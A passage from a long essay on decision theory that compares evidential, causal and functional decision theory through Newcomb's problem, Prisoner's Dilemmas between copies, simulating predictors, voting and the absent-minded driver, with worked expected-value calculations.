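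These models are small, and real participants know much more about themselves than the models represent. Neal accepts that only an experiment could show whether someone can run a valid case, and that practical and ethical obstacles make such an experiment unlikely. So Ahmed may well be right that nobody will ever face Newcomb's problem in this form. Mackie's doubt also remains partly justified, since he had a highly accurate predictor in mind and Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts. But Neal's case involves nothing fantastic, and he has described it in full and explained where its probabilities come from, which is what Bermúdez asked for.

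*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on a chapter of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, suggests running the game on two successive days and filling the second day's box according to the player's first choice. People are probably consistent enough for the first choice to predict the second well. But the scheme fails if the player remembers her first choice and believes the host, because she then already knows what is in the box.

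### The impersonal version

Neal also describes a version in which the predictor knows nothing about the individual participant. It estimates how many people in some population would take one box. If most would, it puts the million in everyone's opaque box. Otherwise it leaves every opaque box empty. Participants learn only the size of the majority, say 80%, and not which choice it makes.

Take a participant who considers herself typical and starts out thinking that either majority is equally likely. If most people take one box, the probability that she does is 0.8, and if most take both, it is 0.2. The probability that the box is full, given that she takes one box, is therefore

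(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

By the same calculation, the probability that the opaque box contains the $1,000,000 is 0.2 if she takes both boxes. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000, the same as if an individual forecast were right 80% of the time. Neal considers the Prisoner's Dilemma and voting closer to this version than to the original problem.

The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument is much weaker here. Either everyone in a population gets the million or nobody does, so the two-boxers in any population leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. A one-boxer can still reply that populations of one-boxers are richer than populations of two-boxers. But no participant chooses which population to belong to, and even in a rich one, a one-boxer gets $1,000 less than a two-boxer.

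It may be hard to find participants who consider themselves typical, since they all know which population they belong to. Neal suggests picking a population that nobody has opinions about, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the last week.

### Neal's case for taking both boxes

Neal thinks participants should take both boxes in all of these cases. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, what they read and where they worship. The predictor is right 80% of the time. It might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, but the participant doesn't know which. When she is about to take both boxes, she expects the opaque one to be empty, which must be because she shares some mix of influences with people who chose before her. Neal says that if she knew exactly what those influences were, she would clearly take both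 boxes. Since this is true whatever the influences are, she should take both without knowing them. He suspects that people come to favor taking only the opaque box partly because nobody can picture so many possible connections at once.

Ahmed rejects the last step of this argument. Suppose the forecast depends on a gene, and after the boxes have been filled the participant gets an unexpected chance to pay $500 for a test that will show which variant she has. Whatever the result, EDT and CDT would both then recommend taking both boxes. The philosopher John Pollock, who came up with the gene example, concluded that she should take both boxes now and keep the $500, and Neal agrees. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem, because her choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box only until she learns the result. Anyone who assumes that this makes no difference is already assuming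 that EDT is false.

That seems a fair answer, but it implies that an EDT agent should refuse the test even if it is free, unless taking the test is itself evidence about the box. Suppose that the two variants are equally common and the forecast is right 80% of the time. A participant who takes the test will end up with both boxes and an average of $501,000, before any fee, while EDT values one-boxing without the test at $800,000. The agent in Wells's story similarly pays not to see the light. Causalists will count this refusal against EDT, while committed one-boxers can accept it. Neal's scenarios show that Newcomb's problem is not too strange to have an answer, but anyone who rejected the original dominance argument can reject his version for the same reason.

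### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that self-knowledge always has the same effect on a rational agent as knowing the trait had in the example above. If he was right, EDT recommends two boxes after all. His argument is called the tickle defense, after an imaginary signal. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes an agent who feels a tickle in her finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether the tickle is there, her choice gives her no further evidence about the million. Eells thought that people could know their own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge would have the same effect without any such signal.

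In Khan's presentation, C is the common cause of the choice, A, and the state of the box, S, and T is a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires.

1. C can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Given T, it makes no further difference, so P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
2. The agent knows T, so for her P(A | C) = P(A | not-C).
3. Independence works in both directions, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A), and her choice is no evidence about the common cause.
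4. Her choice was evidence about the box only because it was evidence about the common cause. So P(S | A & T) = P(S | T), and EDT uses the same probabilities as CDT.

The first step is the weakest. Neal argues that because everyone in Newcomb's problem has the same information about the game and wants the money, people who choose differently must be using different decision rules or applying them with different skill. A gene or an upbringing could affect which rule people use or how well they apply it. Eells assumed that rational people would all settle on the same rule whatever their background. Neal answers that people who have thought hard about the rule still disagree after fifty-seven years of argument about Newcomb's problem, so many of them must be wrong.

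David Lewis granted that the defence works for a fully rational agent who knows herself perfectly. But, as Huttegger reports, he thought decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are until they act.

### Sobel's popcorn

Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, grants everything Eells says about screening off and argues that EDT can still give the wrong answer. He imagines wanting popcorn at a cinema but being nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. When there is popcorn, and only then, the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He thinks he is very suggestible, and is nearly sure that he will go to the lobby only if the signal has influenced him. Going would therefore be an almost certain sign that there is popcorn. A wasted trip would be very bad, so under CDT he should stay in his seat.

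EDT recommends that he go. When he reconsiders, he notices that he is inclined to go. This makes him more confident that there is popcorn, which strengthens the inclination. By the end of his deliberation, his choice may give him no further evidence about the popcorn, as Eells wanted. But by then he is nearly certain that there is popcorn, and his only reason is that EDT recommended going to get it.

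In Newcomb's problem this mistake would be harmless, because two-boxing is better whatever the agent believes about the box. In the cinema case the best act depends on whether there is popcorn, so it matters how he arrived at his belief. Sobel adds that the story doesn't need the subliminal signal. The manager could be good at forecasting who will buy popcorn and stock the counter accordingly, much as shopkeepers do.

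Jeffrey tried to repair EDT by telling agents to choose whatever would still look best if they had finally decided on it. Sobel shows that this can also fail in the cinema case. If the moviegoer has decided to stay, the news that he was going anyway would suggest that the signal had influenced him and that there was popcorn, so going would look better. If he has decided to go, a failure to go would probably be due to some accident unrelated to popcorn, and going would still look best. Jeffrey's rule therefore tells him to go.

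### Thinking it through

Eells did not explain in enough detail how an agent comes to know her own mind. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent gradually becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher expected value. He assumed that the difference between the two acts' expected values shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either choice.

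The result is awkward for Eells. Suppose x is an agent's probability of two-boxing and the gap is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), which is 0.8 when she is undecided. EDT then favours one-boxing, so x falls, and the gap falls with it. When x reaches about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts have equal value. If x falls any lower, EDT favours two-boxing and x rises again. She therefore ends up almost certain, but never completely certain, that she will take one box. Only an agent who begins more than 99.9% confident of two-boxing ends up certain of it.

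Huttegger objects that Skyrms's agent stops thinking too soon. Her two options have equal value, but her choice is still evidence about the box, so she may have more to learn about herself. In Huttegger's model, the gap between the box's chance of being full if she takes one box and its chance if she takes both keeps shrinking as she reflects, whichever way she is leaning. She may lean towards one box at first, but once the gap falls below the threshold, even if it stays above zero, two-boxing has the higher value and she ends up certain that she will take both.

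Khan replies that this works for Newcomb's problem but not for a case called Death in Damascus. Tereza must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who is good at predicting where she will be, is waiting in one of the two cities. Survival is worth 10 to her and fleeing costs 1. EDT prefers staying if

P(Death in Aleppo | stay) + P(Death in Aleppo | flee) > 0.9,

and prefers fleeing if the sum is lower. Deliberation brings the two probabilities together. If they move towards each other at the same speed, their sum never changes, so Tereza's decision depends entirely on the probabilities she started with. Sophisticated versions of CDT recommend fleeing with a probability of 0.474, and Huttegger's deliberator reaches that figure only under very special assumptions. In Newcomb's problem EDT's advice depends on the difference between the two probabilities, and that is exactly what deliberation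 removes.

Even if we accept the model, it reconciles the two theories only in some problems. Huttegger himself limits it to agents whose choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they endorse. An agent who thinks the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides has no reason to expect reflection to make the two theories agree.

### What the predictor must know that the agent does not

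A predictor with no access to the agent's mind can have this advantage if it knows which category she is in and she doesn't. This is plausible if the categories depend on a gene variant or her brain size, but not if they depend on her height.

Or she may know her category but not how people in it behave. Suppose she knows she has the trait that half of people have. She thinks it equally likely that 70% of people with the trait and 30% of those without it take one box, or the reverse. The predictor has a table of how other people in each group chose, and it fills the opaque box for members of the group that mostly takes one box. If she takes one box, her probability that hers is that group rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and if she takes both, it falls to 0.3. EDT therefore still values taking one box at $700,000 and taking both at $301,000, as it did when she didn't know whether she had the trait.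 The predictor knows nothing about her that she doesn't know herself, and if she read its table, EDT would agree with CDT that she should take both boxes.

A defender of Eells can reply that the agent will notice which way she is leaning, and that this already tells her most of what her choice would tell her about which category of people she belongs to. But with the usual payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, her leaning has to tell her nearly all of it. If the last argument she thinks of before choosing is even slightly more likely to occur to people in one category than in another, the probability that she belongs to a given category can still differ by more than 0.001 between her two choices.

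None of this depends on how she reasons, so these cases pass the swap test. The predictor needs only a fact that is still correlated with her choice after she accounts for everything she knows, including her own inclinations.

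## Is it enough that the other player is a copy of the agent?

A copy's choice is correlated with the agent's even if nobody makes a forecast. Philosophers discuss such cases as versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players in separate rooms each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other player faces the same table.

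| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice she makes. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 3q, because she gets 3 if the other player matches her and nothing otherwise. Defecting is worth 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q. EDT therefore recommends cooperating when 3q > 5 − 4q, or q > 5/7 (about 0.71).

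Under CDT, the agent holds fixed her credence p that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, so defecting is better by p + 1. CDT recommends defecting at every p, even if she is certain that the other player is her exact copy.

### From the predictor to the fellow prisoner

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis argued that this disagreement is the same as the one in Newcomb's problem. In his version, each prisoner may take a transparent box containing $1,000. Lewis calls taking it "ratting". A prisoner who leaves the box gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner receives $1,000,000. Each prisoner can therefore reason that he will get the million only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand behind, and that nothing he does now affects whether he gets it.

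In Newcomb's problem, the first two points are the same, and the million depends on a forecast or, as Lewis argued, on any process that could have produced one. He thought the best such process was to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer, and it could be a poor one, since EDT's threshold with these prizes is still only 50.05%. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the fellow prisoner.

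José Luis Bermúdez objects that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, by definition, neither player knows anything about the other's choice, so the choices can't be correlated as Newcomb's problem requires. Neal replies in *When to take one box, when to take two* that this is a dispute about terminology, which doesn't tell two similar prisoners what to do.

Lewis thought it rational to rat even if the prisoners are certain to decide alike, for the same reason that he favoured taking both boxes. But his comparison of the two problems removes an excuse for ignoring Newcomb's problem. People who don't trust their intuitions about "goofball cases" still have to deal with Prisoners' Dilemmas, which Lewis called "deplorably common in real life".

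### Nobody has to read anyone's mind

The access test gives an unusually clear result here, because whoever assigns the prisoners' payoffs needs to know what both of them did but nothing about either of them beforehand. Copying a program requires access to its code but not an understanding of it, and two robots from the same production line can be copies of each other without anyone having planned it.

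The case also passes the swap test. Leaving the thousand behind amounts to taking one box, so the programs from the earlier example can play Lewis's version. Two copies of Calculator, which one-boxes after working out EDT's expected values, get a million each. If we replace one copy with Lookup, which prints "one box" without calculating anything, both players still get a million.

A copy matches the agent only because they started out the same, so unlike a good predictor, it doesn't respond to later changes in the agent. If Grabber, a program that always takes both boxes, replaces one copy of Calculator after the copying, Grabber gets $1,001,000 and the remaining Calculator gets nothing. A good predictor would have noticed the replacement and left Grabber's opaque box empty.

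### Two programs that cannot differ

CDT's advice looks worst when both players are the same deterministic program, running on separate machines with identical inputs. Unless a machine malfunctions, the players will make the same choice.

Nate Soares builds a case of this kind in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*. The red player holds a green token and the green player holds a red one. A token is worth $200 to the player of the same colour and $100 to the other. Each player can keep their token or give it to the other player. They get $200 each if both give and $100 each if both keep. If only one gives, that player gets nothing and the other gets $300.

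If p is the probability that the other player gives, giving is worth 200p and keeping is worth 300p + 100(1 − p) = 200p + 100. Keeping is always worth $100 more, so CDT recommends it. Soares doesn't object much to this when the players are strangers. But if a program that can't tell red from green plays against a copy of itself, both must make the same choice, so they get either $200 each or $100 each. CDT still recommends keeping, because the program would be better off keeping whether its copy gave or kept, and each copy gets $100. Soares's diagnosis is that CDT evaluates a change in one program's decision while holding the other's fixed, although the two decisions are necessarily equal.

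The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point decades earlier. Leslie (1991) imagines having a double in the other half of the universe who does whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone in the right way over here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done. He also thinks Lewis failed to accept the force of his own argument.

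In Newcomb's problem, one of causalists' usual defences is that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. They can't say this about the token trade, because nobody has set out to reward anyone. Two programs that give their tokens are better off only because each now holds the token it values more.

### What the causalist can still say

Causalists can reply that keeping the token was right for each program, given that the other kept its token too. If only one had given its token away, that program would have ended up with nothing.

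In *One David Lewis defects on another* (2026), by transhumanist_atom_understander, two identical robots built to follow Lewis defect on each other. A critic tells one of them that if it had cooperated, the other would have cooperated too. The robot answers that the other would have defected regardless. The critic and the robot agree about everything that happened in both rooms. They disagree only about a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, so more observations of the robots wouldn't settle the disagreement.

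Any deterministic agent that deliberates has to suppose something impossible about itself, so it is not enough to object that CDT considers impossible outcomes. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (2026), by transhumanist_atom_understander, is about a robot that delivers pizzas. If the robot is deterministic and takes one route, it is logically impossible for it to have taken the other, yet it had to compare the two in order to choose. A decision theory also has to specify what else changes along with the supposed act. CDT changes only the act's effects, which is a principled place to stop, but a program that follows it has to plan as if its copy could act differently from it.

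The program loses no money it already had, and it has no reason to regret keeping its token once it learns that its copy kept its token too. The case does support the first of the four charges against CDT, that its followers win less. It also seems to support the fourth charge, that CDT's advice is plainly wrong, more strongly than Newcomb's problem does, because readers can't blame a strange predictor.

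### Neal's embezzlers

Neal defends defecting with an example about two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Each has authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other, and at the last moment each can replace it with a payment of $1,000 to herself. Each cares only about her own money and knows little about how the other makes decisions, and they will never meet again.

According to Neal, this resembles the impersonal Newcomb problem, because nothing predicts Alice in particular. If Sue is a rough simulation of Alice, she is just as good a simulation of any other embezzler of the same type. If embezzlers from a single population are paired at random, those who cooperate end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who defect. As in the impersonal problem, cooperators can come out ahead only in comparisons between groups, and Alice can't control which group she belongs to. Neal thinks that any remaining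 discomfort about defecting is a moral intuition, which doesn't apply to people as selfish as these.

This is a good argument about people who are merely similar, but much of it no longer applies when the players are exact copies. If every embezzler plays against a copy that can't choose differently, every cooperator gets $1 million and every defector gets $1,000. Neal could treat each pair as a separate group and repeat that nobody controls which group she is in. But the only difference between a cooperative pair and an uncooperative one may be what its members decide, and the two sides' dispute is over whether Alice controls that.

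### One function, computed twice

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) try to justify cooperating with a copy while keeping CDT's emphasis on what would happen if the agent chose differently. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. She asks which output would have the best results if everything that computes the function, including her copy, returned it.

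Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two players to calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both calculators work and one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will show 7336 too, even though neither affects the other and their designs may differ. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on the same function. This dependence is more than a correlation. If a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are correlated, but buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

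A CDT agent imagines a different act and changes only what that act causes, whereas an FDT agent imagines a different output and changes everything that subjunctively depends on it, including her copy's choice. The FDT agent therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperates. EDT also recommends cooperating, but because her choice is evidence about what the other player will choose. Any correlation could provide such evidence, so if two players tend to choose alike only because of a statistical coincidence, EDT could recommend cooperating where FDT does not.

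### What would happen if a program did what it doesn't do?

A deterministic function, like a working calculator, can't give a different output for the same input. If the function in fact returns "defect", an FDT agent who asks what would happen if it returned "cooperate" is asking about a mathematical impossibility. Philosophers call claims about what would follow from an impossibility counterpossibles. Ordinary logic can't separate the true ones from the false ones, because anything follows from a contradiction. We could derive both that the cooperating program would get $200 and that it would get a billion.

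Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning, and call the lack of one FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They consider avoiding such reasoning by having the agent imagine that she used a different function. But if she faces a predictor, she would also have to imagine it responding as if her actual function had behaved differently, which raises the same problem. They describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical", since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, also considers the need for a theory of counterpossibles a central challenge for FDT.

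Jessica Taylor takes a harsher view in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (2026, posted as jessicata). FDT needs a graph that shows how changing a logical variable would affect other variables. For ordinary causes, we have an established account of how to learn such a graph from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no equivalent for logical facts. Taylor argues that the problem isn't well posed, because there are no facts about what would be true if a program returned an output that it doesn't return. She concludes that FDT is ill-defined and that nobody can adequately formalise it.

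The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. A mathematician who reasons from an unproved conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, and can drop the supposition if it leads to a contradiction. An FDT agent needs to know what would follow even from outputs that her function doesn't produce, and which other mathematical facts to hold fixed. The intended answer is obvious for an exact copy, but that doesn't provide a general rule.

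Partial copies raise a further problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another defence of FDT, says that a full specification of the theory would also need a notion of similarity between algorithms. If we edit a copy one line at a time until it has nothing in common with the original, FDT needs a rule for when the two stop computing the same function, or for how to treat them when they partly do. William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the theory produces implausible discontinuities. The post *pragmatic fdt and predictors as game theory* responds by giving up on an abstract definition of sameness and ignoring logical counterfactuals.

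Even if Taylor is right, CDT is no better off in the token trade. A critic can think that the program should give its token away without having a complete theory of why. EDT also recommends giving it away, and doesn't need counterpossibles to do so, as long as the program hasn't already worked out what it will do.

### How alike do the players have to be?

A copy of someone's whole mind would reproduce even her idlest doodle, but, as *notes on can you control the past* points out, it is much easier to find someone who would merely make the same choice in one limited problem. How reliably the two must match for EDT to recommend cooperating depends on the payoffs. Let L be the gap between the best and worst payoffs, which players get when their choices differ, and let G be the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The threshold is

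q > L / (L + G).

| Payoffs, from best to worst | L | G | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 | $1,001,000 | $999,000 | 0.5005 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.714 |
| $300, $200, $100, $0 | $300 | $100 | 0.75 |

Lewis's low threshold therefore comes from his very unequal prizes. With more ordinary payoffs, being the same sort of person is often not enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. Suppose that Alice considers herself a typical member of a population and initially thinks every rate of cooperation from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Whichever option she chooses, her probability that another member would choose the same one is then 2/3. That is high enough with Lewis's payoffs, but not with either of the others. Learning how people like her choose will usually weaken the connection between her choice and theirs further. Neal calculates that even with Lewis's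 payoffs, EDT stops recommending cooperation once her knowledge is equivalent to having seen about 1,000 earlier choices, split equally between cooperating and defecting.

The correlation also has to hold given whatever she already knows about herself. Arif Ahmed answers the tickle defence, in a passage that Neal quotes, by suggesting that the players might share a chancy way of deliberating. She then couldn't predict the conclusion of this kind of deliberation from her desires or from her inclination halfway through, and could find out only by deciding. This seems plausible for two runs of a program with the same random seed. If the players are people, she would need evidence that they still tend to reach the same conclusion when they have the same desires and the same inclinations along the way.

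Exact copies can also act differently if they see different things, which is why the program in the token trade must not know its colour. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (2026), by loops, describes 1,000 identical deterministic agents who can each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000. Agents with identical observations will either all volunteer and lose $1 each or all refuse and get nothing, so they should refuse. If each agent has a different serial number, they could all follow the rule that only number 1 volunteers, and the other 999 would get $1,000,000 each. CDT and EDT still recommend that every agent refuse. The post suggests that FDT does too if each agent chooses an act after seeing her number, but that agents who choose a whole policy can pick such a rule. But many rules are equally good, and FDT doesn't specify which one they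 should choose.

### Voting with people like oneself

Ahmed treats voting in a large election as a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. A single vote almost never changes the result, but a voter may take her own decision as evidence about what like-minded people will do. To keep the example simple, we can assume that voters are selfish. As Neal explains, someone who cares about everyone the result affects may have a good causal reason to vote, because the total benefit grows with the size of the electorate as fast as the chance of one vote changing the result shrinks.

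Neal imagines a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote yes. Suppose that 80% of them support the proposal, and that a supporter thinks it equally likely that 65% or 60% of supporters will turn out. The yes vote will then be 52% or 48% of the electorate, so the proposal passes only with the higher turnout. If she considers herself typical of the supporters, her probability that it passes is

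0.65 / (0.65 + 0.60) = 0.52

if she votes and

0.35 / (0.35 + 0.40) ≈ 0.47

if she stays at home. EDT recommends voting when the difference between these probabilities, about 0.053, is greater than the cost of voting divided by the benefit to her of winning. If winning is worth $1,000 to her, she should vote as long as it costs her less than about $53. CDT counts only the chance that her own vote tips the result, so it tells her to stay at home unless voting costs almost nothing.

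The election officials can count ballots without knowing anything about how she thinks, and her vote counts the same however she decided, so the case passes both tests. The correlation is more fragile. A reliable poll of the likely turnout would screen off her choice from the result. The correlation also depends on her seeing herself as typical of the other supporters, and someone who votes because of an argument about decision theory may well not be.

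Neal gives another example in which the correlation works against the voter. Tolerant people tend to support the liberal candidate, and conscientious people the conservative one. The voter is both tolerant and conscientious, and supports the liberal. She thinks her decision is evidence about whether other conscientious people will vote, but not about anyone else. If she votes, she should expect a higher turnout among conscientious people, most of whom oppose her candidate. Under EDT she should therefore stay at home even if voting is no burden to her, whereas under CDT she should vote if the burden is small enough. Neal finds EDT's reasoning bizarre. A committed follower of EDT could accept the conclusion, but she would be withholding a vote from the candidate she wants to win because casting it would be evidence that more of the candidate's opponents will vote.

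## What if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, or the agent forgets?

The copies in the token trade play for their own money. A predictor could instead run a copy of the agent only to see what it chooses, and then fill the boxes for the original. If the agent can't tell whether she is the original or the copy, CDT can recommend taking one box, even though running a copy is the most literal form of mind reading.

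### Does near-perfect prediction require a simulation?

Neal's questionnaire predictor is right perhaps 70% or 80% of the time. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, he argues that 99.99% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts. Some people's choices depend on whether they recall a certain memory while they deliberate, or whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Data about other people can't predict such events, because nobody else has the same brain. The predictor would have to measure the participant's brain and the room she will sit in, then run the simulation before she starts to deliberate.

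Simulating the participant is far beyond current technology, and quantum physics rules out a perfect simulation because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. A good simulation may still be possible if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain. Neal suspects that such a simulation could produce a conscious being very like the participant, but that for some participants this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently.

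The argument works by elimination, but it doesn't rule out every other method of prediction. If someone has held a firm view for years, her last choice may predict her next one almost perfectly. If the participant is a program, a predictor with its code may be able to prove what the program will print without running it. Neal treats AI participants as a different problem. They are easy to duplicate exactly, but it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

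### The sum

Suppose the predictor runs one simulation and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulation takes one box. Let s be the participant's credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that either way she wants the real participant to get as much money as possible. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. CDT therefore recommends one box when

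s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000,

or s > 1/1001. If she has no clue which she is, s is 1/2 and one-boxing is better by $499,500. The usual dominance argument fails, because two-boxing is better only if she is the real participant.

EDT also recommends one box, by a margin of $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy. With a nearly perfect predictor, this is about twice CDT's margin, because under EDT her choice is also evidence that her counterpart will take one box.

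Less accurate predictors can work in a similar way. Cooper and colleagues model their 75% accurate predictor as tossing a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it runs a simulation and fills the box according to the simulation's choice. Philosophers disagree about what s should be here. "Halfers" say that finding herself in front of the boxes gives the participant no evidence about the coin, so she should divide the 1/2 probability of tails equally between being the real participant and being the simulation, which makes s 1/4. "Thirders" count the average number of participants and simulations, which is half a participant on heads, half a participant on tails and half a simulation on tails. These three amounts are equal, so s is 1/3.

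Both figures are far above 1/1001. On the thirder's figure, one-boxing is better by about $332,667. There are 1.5 instances of her on average, so the total advantage is $499,000, which is exactly how much more someone committed to one-boxing can expect than someone committed to two-boxing.

The simulating predictor needs complete access to how the agent works, so it has to read the agent's mind in a way the questionnaire predictor does not. It still passes the swap test, because replacing Calculator with Lookup changes neither the simulation's output nor the payoffs.

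### Consciousness, selfishness and evidence

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works the same way as a conscious mind is also conscious. If this is false, the simulation may be a "zombie" that behaves like the participant without experiencing anything. The participant would then know that she is real, and Neal thinks she should take both boxes, as she would if the predictor had used a questionnaire.

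She has to be very sure, though. If c is her credence that the simulation is conscious, and she divides it equally between being real and being simulated, then s is c/2, so she should take one box if c is above about 0.2%. The same calculation applies to someone who only suspects that the predictor uses simulations, a case that Neal leaves aside. A 1% suspicion gives an s of 0.5%, about five times the 0.1% threshold for s.

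Selfishness is a bigger problem. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the simulation chooses, so a simulation that cared only about itself would have no reason to prefer either choice. A selfish participant should then decide as if she were real, and CDT tells her to take both boxes. Neal finds this kind of selfishness bizarre and doubts that it is coherent. He argues that who a person is changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would not care about her own future either.

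This reply is weak because people can care about their future selves without caring about a duplicate in another room, and decision theory normally takes preferences as given. A better reply is that she needs to care only very slightly about the real participant. Suppose that, if she is the simulation, she values each dollar the real participant receives at w dollars of her own. With s at 1/2, CDT recommends one box whenever w is above 0.001.

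This doesn't help CDT in the token trade, where each program wants tokens only for itself and CDT favours keeping whichever copy it is.

The participant must also lack evidence about whether she is real or simulated. If the simulated room had a visible flaw, the simulation could take one box and the real participant, seeing no flaw, could take both and leave with $1,001,000. The predictor would then be wrong, so an accurate predictor has to hide any such clue. But a participant who might be the simulation no longer knows that the predictor filled the boxes before her choice, which was one of Neal's conditions for Newcomb's problem. He accepts that someone could disqualify the case for this reason, and says that Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor would then be impossible. In his view, the intuition that one-boxing is obviously right against such a predictor gives EDT no advantage,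 whether or not the case is disqualified.

### Three simulations

The threshold of 1/1001 assumes that the one simulation decides what goes in the box. Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. Suppose each of the four, including the real participant, independently takes one box with probability p. Her credence that she is real is 1/4. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). CDT's margin in favour of one-boxing is therefore

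−(1/4) × 1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000.

This is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6000, and the larger solution is about 0.99983. That value of p also maximises the real participant's expected winnings, calculated in advance, although they are only eight cents higher than with certain one-boxing.

This p is ratifiable, which is philosophers' term for an act or policy that CDT still ranks best, or equal best, once the agent is sure of choosing it. But two-boxing is ratifiable too. If she expects the other three to take both boxes, her single vote can't change the majority, and one-boxing can only lose her $1,000. An agent who settles on two-boxing leaves with $1,000, so when she is uncertain who she is, CDT can lead her to the best policy but isn't guaranteed to.

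### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also leave an agent unsure which of her decisions she is making, even without a predictor. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and passing both exits leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

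If he can't randomise, his best plan is to keep driving, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving appears to be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2. If he plans to leave instead, any exit he reaches must be the first, and he should drive on, so neither plan is ratifiable.

He can do better by randomising. Let p be the probability that he continues at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

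4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero when p = 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

Now suppose he follows this plan and sees an exit. He always reaches the first exit but reaches the second only two-thirds of the time, so over many trips three-fifths of the exits he sees are first exits. If his credence in being at the first exit is 3/5, and he expects to follow the plan at the other exit, the two acts are worth

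- leaving: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- continuing: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

He has nothing to gain by deviating, so the best plan is ratifiable.

### Can the driver decide for both exits at once?

This result depends on the driver treating his choice at the other exit as fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who assumes that whatever probability he picks now will apply at any later exit. If his credence that he is at the first exit is 3/5, he would want to lower p from 2/3 to 1/3. The only plan he would never want to revise in this way is p = 4/9, which has an expected payoff of only about 1.19 before he sets out.

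Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that a driver at an exit can "determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection", and that, given this, his best plan before the trip is still best on the road. CDT evaluates the choice in the same way, because his action at one exit does not cause his action at the other.

His valuations can still reasonably change on the road. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by the same three authors, a car has an even chance of leaving the highway at each of two intersections. A $30 ticket pays $100 if the car reaches the end, which has a probability of 1/4, so the ticket looks like a bad buy before the trip. But a passenger who buys one at every intersection gains $5 on average, because she buys two tickets on trips that reach the end and often only one on trips that don't.

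In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask what "mysterious psychic process" leads the driver to treat a change of mind as a single event, when he would face identical circumstances at the next exit. This resembles the one-boxer's complaint that CDT ignores what a choice reveals about other choices. A causalist can answer that the driver's change of mind may be evidence about what he would do at the next exit without affecting it.

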